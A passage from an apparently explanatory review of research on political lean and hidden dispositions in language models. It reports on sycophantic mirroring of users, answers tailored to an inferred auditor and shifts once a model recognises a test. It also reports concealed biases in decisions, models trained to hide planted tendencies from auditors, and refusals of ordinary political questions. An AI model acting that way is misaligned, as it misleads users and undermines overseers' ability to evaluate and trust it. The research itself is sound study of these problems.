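A larger change is to replace general questions with actual decisions. Researchers can do this in Switzerland because citizens vote on several national proposals a year and the parties publish recommendations on each one. Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 models, from American, Chinese and European companies, were to the left of the average member.

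Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 real referenda held between 2021 and 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time in the main test, which left eight models. On the questionnaire, these eight generally agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones, although Claude agreed most with the more centrist Green Liberals. On the referenda, their most common best match was Die Mitte ("the centre").

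| Eight leading models | Smartvote questionnaire | Referenda |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between agreement and how far right a party is | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Party they agreed with more | Social Democrats, by 4 points | Die Mitte, by 22 points |

A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the referenda. If avoidance had been hiding a strong left-wing preference, that preference should have shown up in both, because neither format allowed a neutral answer. The result better fits Tam's suspicion that forced answers to general statements predict little about what a model does elsewhere.

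Caution about change may be part of the explanation. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8. Grok rejected 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones. A model that nearly always votes no will agree more often with parties that defend existing law, even if it has no position on the left-right scale. Like a fixed middle answer, a fixed no gives little information about the issue.

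The comparison is limited because the two tests covered different questions and used different scales. The models may also have memorised the referendum results, since GPT-5.4 matched the winning side in 47 of 48 votes. Barmettler argues that memorisation could not explain the shift to the centre, because a result does not indicate which party to agree with. But if centrist parties are on the winning side more often than others, a model that reproduces the results will look centrist. Two models could be tested on eight votes held after their release, and neither did significantly worse on them, but eight votes are too few to rule out memorisation.

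The language and length of the prompt also affected the answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98 percent of the proposals, and Mistral on only half. Gemini refused 98 percent of the time when given a short German summary and 13 percent when given the full official booklet. A researcher who used only the summaries would have concluded that Gemini avoids Swiss politics, even though it usually votes when given the booklet.

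### Arguing instead of asking

Users argue with chatbots more often than they give them questionnaires. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-Bias-Bench, a test built around such arguments. It covers 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, from abortion and gun access to homeopathy and free will. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays a user who is in favour of a claim, against it or undecided. In the direct version, the user asks for the assistant's opinion and presses harder over five turns. In the indirect version, the user argues without ever asking for an opinion.

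A judge model classifies the final reply as agreement, disagreement, neutral or a refusal. If the assistant agrees with both the user in favour and the user against, it is mirroring the user, which researchers call sycophancy. If it takes the same side with at least two of the three users and never takes the other side, it has a position. The table gives the share of the 38 topics in each category.

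| Assistant | Position when asked | Position when argued with | Mirroring when asked | Mirroring when argued with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 55% | 24% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 61% | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 | 55% | 61% | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 21% | 55% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 11% | 21% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 3% | 34% | 95% |
| Median of 13 assistants | 39% | 18% | 50% | 79% |

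The median share of topics with mirroring rose from 50 to 79 percent when the user argued. The paper describes this as a two- to threefold increase, but the medians differ by a factor of about 1.6. Single verdicts are unreliable, since two runs of the same conversation led to the same verdict only 79 percent of the time. The totals are steadier because such errors partly average out.

The assistants rarely stayed neutral under direct pressure. Ten of the 13 had no topic on which they were still neutral with all three users at the end. In one conversation with a user who favoured decriminalising abortion, Opus 4.6 began by calling the subject complex, with substantial arguments on several sides. By the fourth turn, it said that the public health evidence supported the user's view. In Timoneda's later audit, where users pressed only twice, Opus 4.8 nearly always refused to take a position on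 abortion. The two studies differ in model version and language, but the extra turns in the first may also have mattered.

An experiment by Nogueira and colleagues offers a way to tell whether an assistant that abandons neutrality is revealing its own opinion or adopting the user's. They took 55 combinations of assistant and topic in which the assistant had stayed neutral through a discussion with an undecided user. For each combination, a user then argued for the claim in one conversation and against it in another. The assistant ended up on the user's side in 92 of the 110 conversations.

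If a firm opinion had been behind each neutral answer, the assistant should have given way to only one of the two users in each case, or in at most 55 conversations. It gave way in 92, so it must have followed both users in at least 37 of the 55 cases. Most of the neutral answers therefore had no firm lean behind them. A mild lean is still possible, because five turns of argument may be enough to overcome one.

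Stated opinions were only somewhat harder to change than neutral answers. In 200 cases where the assistant had taken a side with an undecided user, an opponent played by Opus 4.6 changed the assistant's verdict 71 percent of the time, and a weaker model did so 59 percent of the time. The gap was smaller against neutral assistants, where Opus succeeded 84 percent of the time and the weaker model 77 percent.

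The best evidence that assistants have preferences they avoid stating comes from conversations with an undecided user. In a sample of 300 conversations that the judge scored turn by turn, assistants that such a user questioned directly had taken a side by the fourth turn 96 percent of the time. The user had stated no view to mirror, so the position seems to have come from the assistant. This assumes the assistant saw the user as neutral, which may be wrong.

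### The user the model has in mind

People adjust their survey answers depending on who interviews them. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether language models do the same (*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, 2026). They gave six models the Political Compass Test and two sets of Pew questions, and collected 30,990 answers. Some prompts included only the question, while others began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

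On the 500 Pew questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans, the researchers measured which party's answers each model's answer was closer to. In a follow-up on 30 of these questions, they asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. The table gives the range across the six models for the first measure and the average for the second.

| Stated identity of the user | Answers closer to Democrats | Model expects the user to want the Democratic answer |
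|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The models answered an unidentified user much as they answered a Democrat. When asked to describe that user, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of replies, often because of the multiple-choice format. Prompts that identified the user as a university researcher produced nearly the same answers as prompts that gave no identity. The usual left-wing result may therefore come partly from the models tailoring their answers to an academic.

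When Törnberg and Schimmel ran the main conditions four times at a temperature of 1, most questions got the same answer every time, but the answers changed when the user changed. A middle answer that never varies across runs may therefore still depend strongly on who is asking.

By the study's distance measure, models moved eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat, but the size of the effect is open to argument because they started near the Democratic end and had less room to move that way. Models might also treat the opening sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative. The researchers reply that models predicted a Democratic answer even without that sentence. This supports their account of the default prompt, but it doesn't rule out role-play when the user claims to be a Republican.

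They also note that the models that started furthest to the left moved furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80. They think a model with a real ideology should have resisted the shift. But if all the models end up in roughly the same place, those that start further away have to move further. A correlation across six models is also fragile.

Some of the left-wing lean persisted when the user did not appear to be an academic. The researchers described the user as a student with homework, an ordinary American filling in a survey, or a retiree who had received one by post. On the 30 most partisan questions, these descriptions moved the answers to the right by at most 0.035 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 when the user was described as a conservative Republican. The models therefore lean left by default with several kinds of user, but a single sentence is enough to reverse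 the lean on most questions.

### Where a lean is stable

The stability of a lean depends on both the topic and the model. When Nogueira and colleagues questioned nine large models directly, seven supported same-sex marriage no matter who was asking. On euthanasia, online betting and veganism, nearly all the models agreed with whichever side the user took. Even on same-sex marriage, at least five of the nine changed category once the user argued.

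If a model had a preference and had only learned not to volunteer it, we would expect its lean to persist when the middle option is removed or the question is reworded. Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 are the best candidates for having such a preference. Opponents got them to change position in only 6 to 27 percent of attempts, while Llama 4 Maverick gave way every time to the strongest opponent. Since those three models mostly held their positions, sycophancy cannot be an unavoidable result of training a chatbot.

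Their behaviour still varied with the format. Haiku mirrored users least, but when users argued, it opposed both those in favour and those against on 21 percent of topics. Its answers on those topics depended on the user as much as those of a model that agrees with everyone. Opus took positions on 55 percent of topics in both formats, but 17 of the 38 topics changed category when the user argued instead of asking.

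## Does a lean remain inside a model that answers neutrally?

All the tests so far rely on a model's answers, which training has shaped. If a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Several groups have found political information in these numbers, including in a model that replies to political prompts with balanced text. It is harder to show that this information amounts to a lean.

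### Two ways to read a model's internal state

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something about a text from its hidden state. Researchers collect hidden states for many texts they have labelled, such as tweets by Republicans and Democrats, and work out a weight for each number in the hidden state. To score a new text, they multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. If a hidden state had three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights were 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, the score would be 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far along that direction the text's hidden state lies.

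*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probes to the methods neuroscientists use to decode brain scans. It describes a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy, using layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. Such a result shows that a simple formula can extract the information from the hidden state, but the model may not use that information when writing a reply.

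Since a probe gives only one number, it can mix several things together. A sparse autoencoder separates them. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each hidden state by adding up a small number of them:

h ≈ b + Σ z_i d_i

Here h is the hidden state, d_i is the direction of feature i, z_i is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. For any one text, nearly all the z_i are zero. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

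### One model before and after tuning

Tam used both tools on Llama 3.1 8B in two papers from June 2026. The first, *The Amplifying Mirror*, built them from the tuned version's hidden states as it read 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4 percent of the time. A probe performed poorly on the earliest layers but worked well from layer 14 onwards. At layer 18, the probe gave a randomly chosen Republican tweet a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one 93.5 percent of the time.

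The two percentages measure different things, and the many tweets without political content lower the first more than the second. Even so, the gap suggests that the model's hidden states contain more partisan information than its direct answers do.

The second paper, *The Neutral Mask*, compares the tuned version with its base model. Tam gave both versions the openings of 84 sentences about political issues, history, science and everyday matters, then scored their hidden states at layer 18. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

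| Result for the 84 prompts | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Lowest and highest scores | −0.500 and 1.253 | −0.011 and 0.388 |
| Different features active on at least one prompt | 706 | 244 |

The base model's text often matched its scores. It scored highest on a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which it completed in the foundation's own voice. It scored lowest on a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which it completed using "we". The tuned model described both organisations from the outside and listed what they do.

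Tam's autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which exactly 64 are active at a time. Five of the features, which Tam calls policy features, responded most strongly to openly partisan tweets, such as attacks on President Biden or calls for social justice. These five were occasionally active on the 84 prompts in the base model but stayed at zero on every prompt in the tuned model.

To test for cause and effect, Tam strengthened or weakened single features while the two models completed 12 of the sentences. Strengthening the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while strengthening a progressive feature made it call them a "moral imperative". In both cases, the tuned model explained what the programmes are designed to do. The changes did not make either model's advice on cooking a steak political.

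Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but stops it from affecting the text the model writes. On this account, the model's neutrality is "functional, not structural".

### Is the structure intact but disconnected?

Tam fitted the probe to the tuned model, so it may not measure partisanship in the base model. Tam acknowledges in a footnote that the base model's scores have no partisan meaning without a probe fitted to that model. One of those scores, 1.253 for half a sentence about a think tank, is also far outside the range the probe was fitted on, where Republican tweets averaged 0.080 with a standard deviation of 0.097. That one prompt accounts for nearly 30 percent of the base model's variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be about 0.20, still almost three times the tuned model's. The scores do become less spread out after tuning, but we can't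 say how much of the lost spread was partisan.

The prompt format may also have contributed. Tuned models normally receive a question inside a chat template, which ends with the same markers whatever the question is. If Tam used the template and read the hidden state at the final token, that token was the same in all 84 readings. This alone would bring the scores closer together and reduce the number of different features. The paper doesn't specify the token or the format.

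The five policy features were inactive on the 84 prompts in the tuned model, but they were rarely active in the base model either. Tam reports only seven activations there out of a possible 420, and three of those were on prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. The features also come from the tuned model's hidden states, so they do become active in that model when it reads partisan tweets, which is good evidence that tuning did not delete them. They may have been inactive on the 84 prompts only because a short, neutrally worded opening does little to activate them.

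Tam's experiment with single features is stronger evidence, because the same change affected one model's text and not the other's. However, the paper presents only four of the comparisons in full, and one is weak because the base model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" both after Tam strengthened the progressive feature and without any intervention.

Tam also notes that the intervention moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models, and takes this as a sign that the tuned model's representations still respond. But adding a fixed set of numbers to any hidden state changes its score by the same amount, even in a model with no political knowledge.

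### A score that partly measures style

The tuned model's average score was 0.169, which is on the Republican side and more than twice the average for Republican tweets. Yet its text was balanced on all the political prompts. Tam therefore used the autoencoder to split the score into parts.

| Part of the tuned model's average score | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant term | 0.114 | 68% |
| Active features | 0.041 | 24% |
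| What the autoencoder failed to rebuild | 0.013 | 8% |

The constant is the same for every prompt, so it cannot reflect the model's position on any particular issue. Tam attributes it to the average position of the tweets used to train the autoencoder, but this does not fit the paper's other figures. The average over all the tweets must lie between the Democratic average of −0.086 and the Republican average of 0.080, and the constant is 0.114. The scores may have different zero points, or the constant may not equal the average. Either way, a score above zero is poor evidence of a Republican lean.

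Most of the net contribution from the active features comes from one feature that responds to formal writing, such as numbered lists, citations and statistics. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that activate it most strongly, but their subjects ranged from civil rights to fentanyl. Tuned models write in this style, so their hidden states move towards the Republican side of the probe whatever the topic.

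Formal style explains less of the score than the net figure suggests. About 34 active features raised the score by a total of 0.232, and about 30 lowered it by 0.191, for a net increase of 0.041. The formal-style feature added roughly 0.03, which is most of the net increase but only about a seventh of the 0.232. We don't know what most of the other features represent. Some could be political and cancel each other out.

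Other researchers have had the same problem with style. *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs* compares models trained on American data with models trained on British data. The direction that separated them at layer 18 correlated strongly with punctuation and text structure. A probe learns whatever distinguishes its two sets of examples, so one trained on text from different political parties may learn their writing styles as well as their politics.

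### How fragile is the neutrality?

In the single-feature experiment, the changes moved the partisan score by several times the average gap between Republican and Democratic tweets, but the text remained balanced. This suggests that the tuned model's neutrality is fairly robust, at least to this kind of interference, although Tam describes it as real but fragile.

The evidence for fragility comes mainly from *The Amplifying Mirror*, where Tam found that altering the whole partisan direction affected the tuned model's text. Tuning therefore cannot have cut the connection completely, although the second paper's strongest wording implies that it did. Both results fit a more moderate reading, in which the tuned model's balanced style does not depend on any one of the tested features, but its text still depends to some extent on the partisan direction.

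Tam also worries that a conversation could add enough signs of the user's politics to the hidden state that the model stops answering neutrally. *The Neutral Mask* does not test this. The audits by Timoneda and by Törnberg and Schimmel found that some models' answers changed with the user's politics, which makes the concern reasonable, but they did not look inside the models. Tam studied only one small model from 2024 and acknowledges that other training methods may produce a different result. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because their weights are not public.

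### Knowing what partisans say

Even if the partisan structure is fully intact, it does not have to be a lean. A political scientist may be able to place every senator accurately on a scale from left to right, but that doesn't tell us how the political scientist votes. A model trained on a large share of the internet needs a similar scale to predict what a senator will say next.

The best-known study of political probes measures this kind of knowledge. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three small chat models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians. They recorded the output of every attention head, a component that moves information between tokens (Llama 2 7B has 1,024). They trained a separate probe on each head to predict the politician's position on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to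 1 (most conservative), which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress.

The best probes, mostly from the middle layers, were accurate for politicians who were not in their training data. Choosing the best of 1,024 probes somewhat inflates any result, but the same probes also predicted the slant of news outlets when the models imitated them, which luck would not explain. The scale inside these models is evidently quite general. It cannot represent the models' own position in this experiment, because one model produced hundreds of different positions depending on the name in the prompt.

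Kim and colleagues also used a probe to mark liberal and conservative passages in essays that Mistral 7B wrote on policy issues. This is closer to measuring a lean, since it tracks the slant of the text as the model writes it. But the wording of the request can produce a slanted passage, and a balanced essay may contain passages of both kinds.

A role can also change how a model relates ordinary words to each other. In *Persona Perspectives* (2026), researchers told models to adopt a liberal or a conservative viewpoint and compared their representations of the 10,000 most common English words. The differences between the roles emerged in the second half of the network's layers. If an instruction can change a model's representations this much, a single reading of the hidden state captures the viewpoint the model is currently representing, which may not be its default.

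*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) interprets the political structure inside models as a mapping from people's circumstances to their likely beliefs. A large study of elections, *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), supports that interpretation. The researchers gave seven open models descriptions of invented voters from six countries. They trained probes on the parties' stated positions, taken from websites that help voters choose a party, and used the probes to find the parts of each network that make a party's name more likely. They then measured how strongly each voter description activated those parts.

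These internal signals often matched real election surveys better than the models' answer probabilities did. In most countries, the advantage was larger in tuned models than in base models. Post-training therefore seems to narrow a model's answers about voters more than its internal associations. The benefit was uneven. In Germany, for example, the internal signals helped when the description gave a voter's age or education, but much less when it gave a view on immigration.

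In Ball and colleagues' experiments, tuned models contained political information that did not show in their answers, which is close to what Tam found. But this information was about how other people vote, and Ball and colleagues state that their findings do not imply that models "hold" preferences or beliefs. Finding such information in a model is therefore not enough to establish that the model has a hidden lean.

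A lean would also require the model's internal position to be off-centre when it is not speaking for anybody else, after allowing for style, and to influence its choices. The second requirement is harder to check. Tianyi Zhang notes in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* that it remains unclear how these internal representations contribute to a model's decisions. Tam's tuned model does not clearly meet either requirement, because most of its off-centre score is a constant and changing single policy features did not make its text partisan.

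The approval-based definition of neutrality that Stray and colleagues tested applies only to answers, so a model could meet it with any amount of partisan structure inside. That structure still matters if we want to predict what the model will do in untested situations.

### Looking for stance rather than knowledge

Looking for a single left–right direction may miss a model's political leanings. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 10,000 statements and divided politics into four dimensions: economic, diplomatic, civil and social. In one version of Llama 3, they found that support for free markets, which they class as right-wing, overlapped with support for civil liberty, which they class as left-wing. A model with strong but opposing tendencies on different dimensions could therefore score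 near the middle of one combined scale. Tam's probe has the same weakness because it was trained only to separate two parties.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, came closer to isolating a stance. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning copies of four small models on subjects such as race and the economy, then looked for neurons whose activity differed between the copies. About 4 percent of neurons differed on every subject, and under 1 percent on only some. Further tests confirmed that the first group influenced answers on all the subjects, while the second mainly influenced answers on the subjects where its activity differed. Most of these neurons were in the top layers, near the output, whereas Kim and colleagues' best probes were in the middle layers. Perhaps the middle layers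 identify the politics of a text and later layers determine how the model expresses a position.

However, the researchers had trained these stances into the copies, so the neurons show where a stance can be located, not that the original models had one. The original models' written answers did lean left on nearly every subject. But the judge, GPT-4o-mini, classified every answer as left-leaning or right-leaning, so it would have had to choose one even for a reply that presented both sides, like those of Tam's tuned model.

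A refusal may hide a lean in some cases but not in others. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silenced Biases*, found that models' refusals can hide preferences for some demographic groups over others. Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, argues that a refusal can also mean that a model lacks the internal features it needs to answer from a given viewpoint, in which case the refusal hides little.

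Kabir compared the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Tam's study, with Google's Gemma 2 9B. When told to answer as a conservative, Llama often refused, especially on divisive social issues, while Gemma usually complied. Kabir then used autoencoders published by other researchers to count the different features active over 126 political statements, and found 18,458 in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama. When Kabir switched off a small set of political features in Gemma, it refused more often too.

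The last result is the most persuasive, because it comes from changing only one model. The feature counts are harder to interpret because different teams built the two autoencoders, and the one for Llama came from the base model, although Kabir used it on the tuned version. Tam's study had the reverse problem, since its tools came from the tuned model.

Tam's results also make it less likely that Llama simply can't argue a conservative case. The tuned version's hidden states distinguish Republican from Democratic tweets very well, and the base version wrote fluently in the voice of a conservative think tank. Unless post-training removed that ability, Llama's tendency to avoid arguing a conservative case is more likely to be a trained habit. The base model's text is better evidence of the ability than its probe scores, which come from a tool built for another model.

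## How well can a hidden disposition be measured at all?

A neutral answer is evasive only if the model has a lean that the answer leaves out. Showing this requires a second measure of the lean and a reason to trust it more than the answer. Ye and colleagues set out two standards that psychologists apply to such measures. A reliable measure gives the same result each time, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. A model that picks the midpoint in fifty runs out of fifty is answering reliably, but its answer may not be a valid measure of its lean.

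### Asking a model to describe itself

The easiest second measure is the model's own description of its behaviour. Older studies found that these descriptions predict behaviour poorly, but those studies used personality questionnaires written for people, which may explain the result. Contreras (2026) tested this possibility in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about habits in which language models differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The 25 models answered every item 30 times at a temperature of 1, each time in a new conversation.

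The answers grouped into five habits. Two are close to what we call avoidance: deference, which includes withholding judgement, and guardedness, which includes refusing ambiguous requests. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies that the same models gave to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them for all five habits, and three AI judges rated all 2,500. The table uses correlations to show how well the sources agreed about which models have more of each habit.

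| Habit | Self-description and people's ratings | AI judges' and people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

A correlation of 0.09 means the self-descriptions account for less than 1 percent of the variation in people's ratings. The guardedness result is the most damaging, because people and AI judges largely agreed about which models are cautious, but the models' self-descriptions did not match those judgments. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

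With only 25 models, the figures for single habits are imprecise. The true correlation for guardedness could plausibly be anywhere from −0.49 to 0.16. Because the human ratings are noisy, even perfect self-descriptions could not have correlated with them above 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the habit. The average correlation across habits is more precise, with an upper limit of 0.18. Self-description is therefore a poor general guide to behaviour, though it may work for a particular habit, most likely verbosity.

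The study also gives a reason to be careful with AI judges. On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have concluded that it worked.

Models do better when the question concerns a specific preference that researchers have trained into them. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were trained to give particular weights to the attributes of the options in a decision. When asked afterwards how much each attribute mattered, the models reported weights that correlated meaningfully with the ones behind their choices. The trained models were not guessing from common sense, because the original versions, given the same decisions, reported weights almost unrelated to those of the trained versions (correlations of 0.10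 and −0.01).

A model can act on a preference before it can describe it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) followed a model with 32 billion parameters through this kind of training, which included no self-reports. Between an early checkpoint and a later one, the model's score for making the right choices rose modestly, to 0.92, while the faithfulness of its reports rose sharply, to 0.83. Neither experiment taught the model to keep its preferences to itself, as developers do with political opinions, so we can't assume that a reticent model would report its leanings as faithfully.

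### When the model recognises the test

Another weakness of questionnaires is that models can recognize them. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality test in late 2023 and varied the number of questions per prompt. As that number increased from 1 to 20, GPT-4's extraversion score rose from 3.00 to 3.74 on a five-point scale and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. All five traits moved in the flattering direction, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

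Two further results suggest that longer prompts changed the answers mainly because they helped the models recognise the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions with over 90 percent accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking one, a single question produced about the same shift as five questions without the hint. Reversing every item cut the effect roughly in half, so part of it depended on wording.

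GPT-4's extraversion score of exactly 3.00, from questions asked one at a time, could easily pass for a neutral personality. It moved most of the way to 4 once the model had seen enough questions. (As with any average of 3, the score doesn't tell us that GPT-4 was choosing the midpoint.)

Those models are now old, but Törnberg and Schimmel found a political version of the effect in six newer ones, which inferred that an unidentified questioner was a researcher who would want the Democratic answer. Which answer is socially desirable evidently depends on the audience. If a model has learned that its developer wants balance on abortion, the desirable answer may be the midpoint. In that case, a model that recognised the test would move towards the middle, whereas GPT-4 moved away from it.

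Models can now recognize tests other than questionnaires. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. The score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also reports that internal probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined.

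Li and colleagues measured only whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they think about being tested unprompted or answer differently because of it. They do cite Anthropic's own report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's spontaneous remarks about being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent over the course of training. For opinion research, a contested statement above a numbered scale is about the most recognisable kind of test, so a measure hidden in an ordinary task should be less affected by this recognition.

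### Watching what models choose

One such measure tests whether a model favours itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran 72 experiments of this kind. In the basic task, a model sees two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and writes one of them after each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. A model with no preference would favour its own name half the time. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87 to 98 percent of answers.

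GPT-4o's preference vanished when it was tested through the API, with scores of 51 and 53 percent. The researchers suspected that the model could not identify itself without the website's opening instructions, which the API lacks. It favoured GPT 91 to 94 percent of the time when they added a line saying that it was ChatGPT, and less than 1 percent of the time when they told it that it was Gemini or Claude.

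The preference also affected advice. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job candidates who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. They also rated security software and a medical chatbot, each built on one of the models. By the researchers' measure, the ratings favoured the option linked to the model's assigned identity 65.6 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated half of the experiments with an added instruction to be "neutral and unbiased", the figure was 64.9 percent.

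Lehr and colleagues describe many of these effects as large, in large part because the models' answers vary so little. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. GPT-4o, told that it was ChatGPT, gave an average of 5.17 out of 7 to a candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. The gap is less than 0.2 points, but d is 0.76 because the standard deviation was only about 0.24. Among human raters with a standard deviation of 1, the same gap would give a d of less than 0.2. Collapsed variance makes a slight lean look strong on this measure, as it does in a forced choice.

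The instruction to be neutral is the most useful part of the design for our purposes, because it shows that a model can keep favouring one side in its ratings even when plainly asked not to. The researchers also take this as evidence against role-play, because a model playing a part would have switched to playing an unbiased judge. I would not rely on that argument, since a model could play ChatGPT and an impartial adviser at once, much as human advisers often act impartial while having a stake in the outcome.

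Favouritism can also affect a model's decision without appearing in the reasons the model gives. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions, and write out their reasoning. Each application came in two versions that differed in one attribute, such as a name or a sentence about religion. The effect size is the difference in acceptance rates between the two versions. The paper counts a bias as unstated if the effect was statistically significant and the reasoning cited the attribute in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the two versions received different decisions.

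Most of the effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In the pairs where its decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of its responses. Otherwise, it described the same debts as manageable in one version and worrying in the other. Every unstated gender bias favoured women, and every unstated racial bias favoured the minority group.

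An effect of 3.7 points would be undetectable in the usual opinion survey, because in fifty runs of a two-option question, chance alone typically moves the result by about 7 points. Over 2,500 pairs of loan applications, the same effect is a net difference of about 92 approvals. Even with thousands of pairs, some findings are shaky, because a third of the reported biases have confidence intervals that include zero.

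### Planting a tendency and looking for it

Nobody knows the true leanings of an ordinary model, so researchers test these methods by giving a model a known tendency and checking whether the method finds it. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants, either openly or without mentioning it. Their method detected most of the hidden biases, always identifying their direction correctly, and correctly excluded all the open ones. But every version of the model they tested was biased, so the test did not measure how often the method would wrongly report bias in an unbiased model.

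Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, did include clean cases. They asked a model general questions about religion or politics, sometimes changed its system prompt to add a slant, and asked again. In the political trials, the new prompt told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not to say so. The method compares the average embeddings of the two batches of answers and uses a shuffling test, like the one Hong and colleagues used, to see whether chance could explain the difference.

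The method detects changes very well, but it needs an earlier batch to compare with, so a model that had been slanted since its release would pass. The clean cases also used the same system prompt both times, so we don't know whether the method would flag a harmless rewording of the prompt.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest of these tests in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 tendencies, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each copy and submitted ten guesses about its tendency. It succeeded if at least one guess was correct.

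*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested AI judges on single responses, half of which contained one of ten kinds of manipulation, including political slant and deliberate vagueness. In one version, the judge was told which kind to look for, and in another it had to spot manipulation of any kind.

| What the method had to find | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bias in decisions (Arcuschin and colleagues) | 85% | No clean models |
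| Slant added by system prompt (Kröger and Barkett) | 98% | 3% |
| One of 14 tendencies, by conversation (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 35.5% | No clean models |
| The same, with the best extra tool | 58.0% | No clean models |
| Manipulation of a known kind, GPT-4.1 (Srivastav and colleagues) | 88% | 10% |
| Manipulation of any kind, GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% |
| Manipulation of any kind, o3 | 48% | 3% |
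| Manipulation of any kind, Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% |

Finding a hidden disposition depends heavily on knowing what to look for. One AuditBench model had a planted scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary questioning, and in 15 of 16 with a tool that generates many varied openings for the model to continue. On the models that had learned most thoroughly not to confess, the average success rate across all tools was only 22 percent.

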